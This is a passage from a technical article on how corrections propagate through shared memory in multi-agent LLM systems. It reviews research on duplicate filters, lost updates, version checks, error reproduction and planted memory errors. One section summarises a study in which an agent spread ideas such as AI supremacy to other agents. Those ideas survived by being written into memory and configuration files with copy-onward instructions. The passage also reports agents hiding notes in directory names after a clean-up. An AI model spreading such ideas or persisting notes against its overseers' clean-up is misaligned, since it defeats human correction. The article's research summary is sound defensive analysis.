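A signature would show only that an agent wrote the record. A better safeguard is to accept "Ward decided" only with a link to a message that Ward typed. TMA-NM and PerMIT both label typed messages separately from agents' notes, so in either system the false record would count as an agent's own writing, whoever it named.

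## Does a correction reach every agent that relied on the old record?

Suppose the shop has correctly decided that r4 should replace r1. The 14-day window still has to be written to the memory store, other agents have to find it, and somebody has to deal with any work they based on the 30-day window in the meantime. A correction can fail at any of these steps, often without anyone noticing.

### Corrections that look like duplicates

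Memory services often reject a new record that closely resembles an existing one, to avoid storing duplicates. But a correction usually resembles the record it corrects. "The refund window is 14 days" differs from "the refund window is 30 days" by one number, so a filter that compares meaning may reject the correction, r4, as a copy of r1.

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found this problem in MemClaw, a commercial memory service for groups of agents. They sent the live service 200 pairs of records, with each pair giving two different values for the same fact, such as the region where a piece of software runs. MemClaw runs a duplicate filter before storing a record and a contradiction check afterwards, so records rejected by the filter are never checked for contradictions. The filter rejected 206 of the 400 records. In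 all 90 pairs where both records were stored, the contradiction check worked, and the newer record superseded the older one within about six seconds.

The 206 rejected records make the problem look bigger than it probably is. The store accepted both records for 90 of the 200 pairs, so it must have accepted exactly one for 14 pairs and neither for 96. A filter that mainly rejected corrections would have accepted the first record of each pair and rejected the second. Rejecting both suggests that the store already held the same text, and Margalit and colleagues report that most of the rejected records were exact duplicates. They tested each fact twice, once with the two writes in sequence and once with both at the same time, which may explain the duplicates. So at most 14 pairs show the failure that would hurt the shop, in which the store keeps one value and rejects the other.

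Three of the five researchers work for Caura.ai, which operates MemClaw, so this is not an independent test. But they did publish the faults they found, and their proposed remedy seems right, which is to check for contradictions before duplicates when a record states its subject, attribute and value separately. However, the contradiction check covers only attributes that MemClaw treats as having one value at a time. In an earlier version of the test, the chosen attribute wasn't one of these, and the service skipped the check without warning. A shop would have to make sure that MemClaw treats its refund window as having a single value.

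### When two agents write at once

A correction can also disappear after it is saved. Suppose the shop keeps its returns rules in a single text record, and two agents edit it on Wednesday morning.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Text in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the rules | | Version 1: "30 days" |
| 10:01 | | Reads the rules | Version 1: "30 days" |
| 10:02 | Saves "14 days" | | Version 2: "14 days" |
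| 10:03 | | Saves "30 days, gift cards excluded" | Version 3: "30 days, gift cards excluded" |

Agent B only meant to add a line about gift cards, but it saved the whole text it had read two minutes earlier, which overwrote the other agent's change and restored the 30-day figure. Programmers call this a lost update. Neither agent received an error message.

A version check prevents this. Agent B has to state which version it started from, and the store rejects its text because version 1 is no longer current. Agent B then reads version 2 and adds the gift-card line. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a program that makes such checks for agents with shared records. Without them, Khan reports, four agents writing to one record under last write wins silently overwrote each other in 20 of 20 trials. The section that the paper cites for this figure describes a different study, so the figure is hard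 to assess. In a better documented test, four agents tried to make 40 contributions to one record. Last write wins kept 10 of them, while version checks with retries kept all 40. Both numbers follow directly from the rules, so the test only confirms that the software works as designed.

Retries can fail too. When 16 agents wrote to one record, 86% of attempts failed because another agent had written first. If each attempt were independent, an agent that gave up after five attempts, the default in S-Bus, would have a 46% chance of never saving its correction. It would need about 20 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

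Checking one record's version number doesn't cover the other records an agent has read. Suppose Agent B writes to r2, the note on order 841, which nobody else is editing. The version number matches, so the store accepts the note, even though Agent B relied on a refund window that Agent A has since corrected. Giving Agent B a snapshot of the store would stop it from combining the old refund window with an exception written for the new one, but wouldn't prevent this error, because the whole snapshot may be out of date by the time Agent B writes.

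S-Bus logs every record an agent fetches and rejects the agent's write if any of those records has changed since. Khan tested this with four GPT-4o mini agents that were designing a data pipeline. Each agent wrote one component and read all four. Without the check, 590 of 639 writes (92%) came from an agent that had read an outdated version of another component. With the check, none of 638 did, but S-Bus rejected about 15 writes per trial.

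Khan didn't compare the quality of the designs, so the result doesn't show that 92% of the writes were wrong. In a separate test of 600 runs in which each agent had its own record, a language model judged every result coherent, with or without the check. S-Bus rejects a write if any record the agent fetched has since changed, whether or not the change matters.

Keeping every write can make a record worse. When four agents edited the same record, a model judged the result contradictory in all 90 trials with the check and in 77 of 90 under last write wins. The check had kept several incompatible edits instead of one. In the shop, Agent B could read "14 days", disagree, and save "30 days" again with a valid version number, much as retries got around MemTX's rule on late writes. Khan recommends that agents take turns when they have to share one record. Asking a model to merge the edits is less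 predictable. When GPT-4o mini merged the same conflicting pair twice, the two results shared less than 60% of their words in two thirds of 45 cases.

### How soon other agents see the correction

Even after r4 is in the store, an agent that looks up the refund window may not see it immediately. Processor designers specify when, and in what order, one processor's writes become visible to the others. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, argue that agent memory needs similar guarantees and that nobody has yet defined them.

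In MemClaw, the delay was short because the service finishes its processing before it confirms a write. Margalit and colleagues wrote eight facts in its strictest mode and searched for each one immediately. All eight appeared in the first search, after a median of 0.83 seconds, which is about as long as a search takes. In the contradiction test, the median write took 1.8 seconds and the slowest 1% took more than 19 seconds. Eight facts are a small sample. The researchers had earlier reported a delay of tens of seconds, but their own test program turned out to have caused it.

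The system takes longer to mark the old record as outdated. The contradiction check runs after the write and can take about six seconds, so a search in that interval could return both r1 and r4 as current. This rarely matters when an agent is answering a general question, but it could matter when an agent is about to pay a refund.

Agents can also miss a correction that is already searchable. In another test, agents in the same group as the writer found a new fact in 117 of 120 attempts. In the other three, similar records kept the new one out of the search results until the 30-second time limit. Agents would probably miss more new facts in a store with many near-identical records.

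Access rules can also hide a correction. MemClaw can show a record to one agent, one group or the whole company. If r1 is visible to the whole company but an agent saves r4 for the support team only, every other team will still read "30 days".

### Finding what came from the old record

Dealing with r2 and r3 requires a record of where they came from. Margalit and colleagues stored 50 chains of four records, in which an observation led to a hypothesis, then a fix, then a check that the fix had worked. MemClaw returned all 50 chains complete, with the correct writer listed for every record, and each step took about 0.3 seconds.

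The MemClaw test was an easy case, because the test program supplied every link and no chain branched. In Tether's tests, the writer missed up to a third of the links when users mentioned a dependency in a different session. The MemClaw test also traced links backwards from the last record in each chain, which is what an auditor needs to find out where r2 came from. A correction has to be traced forwards, from r1 to everything that depends on it. Stored links make that possible, but the test didn't cover it.

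### Errors that come back in new rules

Even when the links between records are complete, an error can still spread through what agents do. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that learn from their own past tasks. Such an agent draws a rule from its task records, follows it in later tasks, and then draws new rules from the records of those tasks. A mistake in the first rule can therefore reappear in a later one, even if the model that writes the later rule never sees the first. The paper calls this error reproduction.

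For example, r1 might lead to the rule "approve refunds on orders up to 30 days old", under which agents approve 50 refunds. If the shop later deletes the rule, the records of those 50 approvals stay in the store. A model that derives new rules from them could easily infer that a 25-day-old order qualifies. As Wang and colleagues point out, deleting a rule changes neither the task records it influenced nor the rules that agents have already drawn from them. Leaving the affected task records out when writing new rules would keep agents from relearning the deleted rule, but this requires a way to identify those records.

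The direct evidence that errors carry over from one rule to the rules derived from it is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the success rate of tasks that used it was at least five percentage points lower than that of tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 points. But difficult tasks could produce both the bad ancestor and the bad descendant, and the paper doesn't report how many rules were in each group.

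The evidence for their remedy is stronger. Their agents keep the task records, write fresh guidance for each new task when it seems useful, and discard that guidance afterwards. The table compares this with storing the guidance for reuse, on household tasks (ALFWorld) and simulated online shopping (WebShop).

| Model and test | Success, guidance discarded | Success, guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
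| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance helped in all four settings, though much less with the stronger model. Checking rules before storing them wasn't an adequate substitute. When the researchers gave their own system a fixed set of rules that GPT-5.5 had approved, its success rate on WebShop fell from 56% to 44%.

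Discarding guidance doesn't end the loop, because the task records still show what an agent did under bad advice. This experiment also didn't plant a mistake and then correct it, so the shop can't learn from it how quickly a known error would fade. Discarding guidance also means losing good rules, which are useful. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. A shop with few rules and a reliable policy document is probably better off keeping the rules and rewriting them from the policy whenever it changes.

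### How far a wrong record travels

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in the records of an assistant that remembers long conversations containing text and images. They removed a fact from a record in some runs and replaced it with a plausible wrong value in others. The assistant, running on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, then processed the rest of the conversation and answered questions. For comparison, the researchers repeated each run with a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences.

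By the end of the conversation, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory. Later merges had restored the right values in the other 20%. Whether an error led to a wrong answer depended mostly on whether the assistant had other evidence for the fact, in another record or a saved image.

| Planted error | Other evidence | Cases | Wrong answers | Wrong answers after a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
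| Fact removed | No | 49 | 61% | 2% |
| Fact removed | Yes | 81 | 9% | 4% |
| Wrong value | No | 75 | 71% | 3% |
| Wrong value | Yes | 58 | 12% | 2% |

This is a good reason to keep several sources on important facts, provided they are independent, unlike r1, r3 and r5. In the test, the other evidence was correct because the researchers had altered only one part of the conversation. The test also involved one assistant with its own memory, so it doesn't measure how an error spreads between agents.

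Citations did not protect against planted values either. When a planted value led to a wrong answer, the assistant quoted the altered record 97% of the time, so an employee who checked only for a source would have approved the answer.

MemDoctor, the paper's repair system, works backwards from an answer. It prompts the model to check whether the records were misread, then whether the search missed a relevant record, then whether an earlier version of a record contained the missing fact. If none of these explains the problem, it rewrites the record from the original conversation. It accepts a diagnosis only if the evidence the model cites is actually in memory. With the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, MemDoctor corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers and made 44 of 1,244 correct answers wrong, which raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%.

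The gain is modest partly because a false record is hard to detect from the store alone. When the 30B model wasn't told that its answer was wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of the cases with a planted value. When it was told and given up to five rounds, it identified the stage where the error began in 67% of 247 planted failures of all kinds. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if every record and every earlier version repeats the same mistake, comparing them can't reveal it. In that case, something outside the store has to flag the error.

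Jiang and colleagues also discarded each repair before asking the next question. Their results therefore show that an agent can fix its own answer, but not that the fix would help the next agent that reads the same record. Answers broken by a repair would be a greater worry in a shared store, because the mistaken repair could mislead every agent that reads it.

### Ideas that agents write back

Some text is especially hard to remove because it tells agents to pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied such text in a team of six coding agents. One agent started with instructions to spread an idea, such as protecting whales or putting AI systems in charge of humans, and at first could do so only by sending messages. The researchers had refined the instructions by having a model rewrite them repeatedly and keeping the versions that spread best. They counted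 an agent as converted only if, at the end, its memory file clearly argued for the idea.

The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas spread more widely, and some GPT-5.4 agents ended up with notes on the rights of machines. Few agents adopted an idea when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass it on. In a second experiment, agents met briefly and lost their context between sessions. An idea could survive this if it led agents to write it into memory and configuration files, with instructions to copy it onward.

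Deleting such an idea from a shared store may therefore achieve little while one agent still has it in a private file. OpenAI's agents likewise kept their notes after a clean-up by moving them into directory names. An ordinary record such as r1 contains no request to copy it, so it should be less likely to return, though r5 shows that an old value can come back without such a request.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions stopped almost all of the spread. This precaution is very easy to take, but it only helps prevent agents from adopting an idea and doesn't show how to clean up a team that already has. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the present risk as real but limited, which fits their results, since they had to search for instructions that made an idea spread.

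### What a correction in the store can't change

Because the refund that an agent paid on Tuesday is outside the memory store, MemTX can flag it as relying on r1 but can't undo it. None of the repairs above can undo it either. MemTX can flag the refund only if the shop was already logging which records each payment relied on when the agent paid it.

A correction also doesn't reach agents' private copies. According to Yu and colleagues, most real systems give each agent its own working memory and share only selected items. An agent that copied "30 days" into its own notes on Monday will still have it after the shop retracts r1. If every private copy kept the identifier and version of its source record, a program could compare versions before the agent used the copy. This check would still miss paraphrased copies that don't link to their source.

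Copies already in an agent's context are the hardest to deal with. Replacing r1 in the store doesn't change the text a model is already reading, and agents often work from such text. In one of Khan's tests, agents had fetched only 26% of the records they referred to in the same step. S-Bus logs earlier fetches during a session, so it can catch many of these cases when the agent writes to the store. It can't catch an agent that reasons from an old copy but gives the current version number. Khan set up 499 runs like this, and the version check accepted the agent's writes.

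A model judged only 29% of the runs with one outdated agent corrupted, compared with 41% of runs in which every agent had up-to-date text. All four agents were editing one record, and Khan suggests that the up-to-date agents kept proposing the same change while the outdated one worked on something else. Old text is therefore not always harmful, but it can still do harm when it states something like a refund window.

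When a record is corrected, the model has to read the new version and redo the work that relied on the old one. Fetching the new version in the background isn't enough. Khan tried a program that detected when an agent mentioned a record, fetched the latest version and updated the log, but didn't make the model write its text again. In all 20 trials, the final records were as corrupted as with no check at all. For the shop, the simplest precaution is to have a program fetch the refund window again just before each payment and send the case back to the agent if the window has changed.
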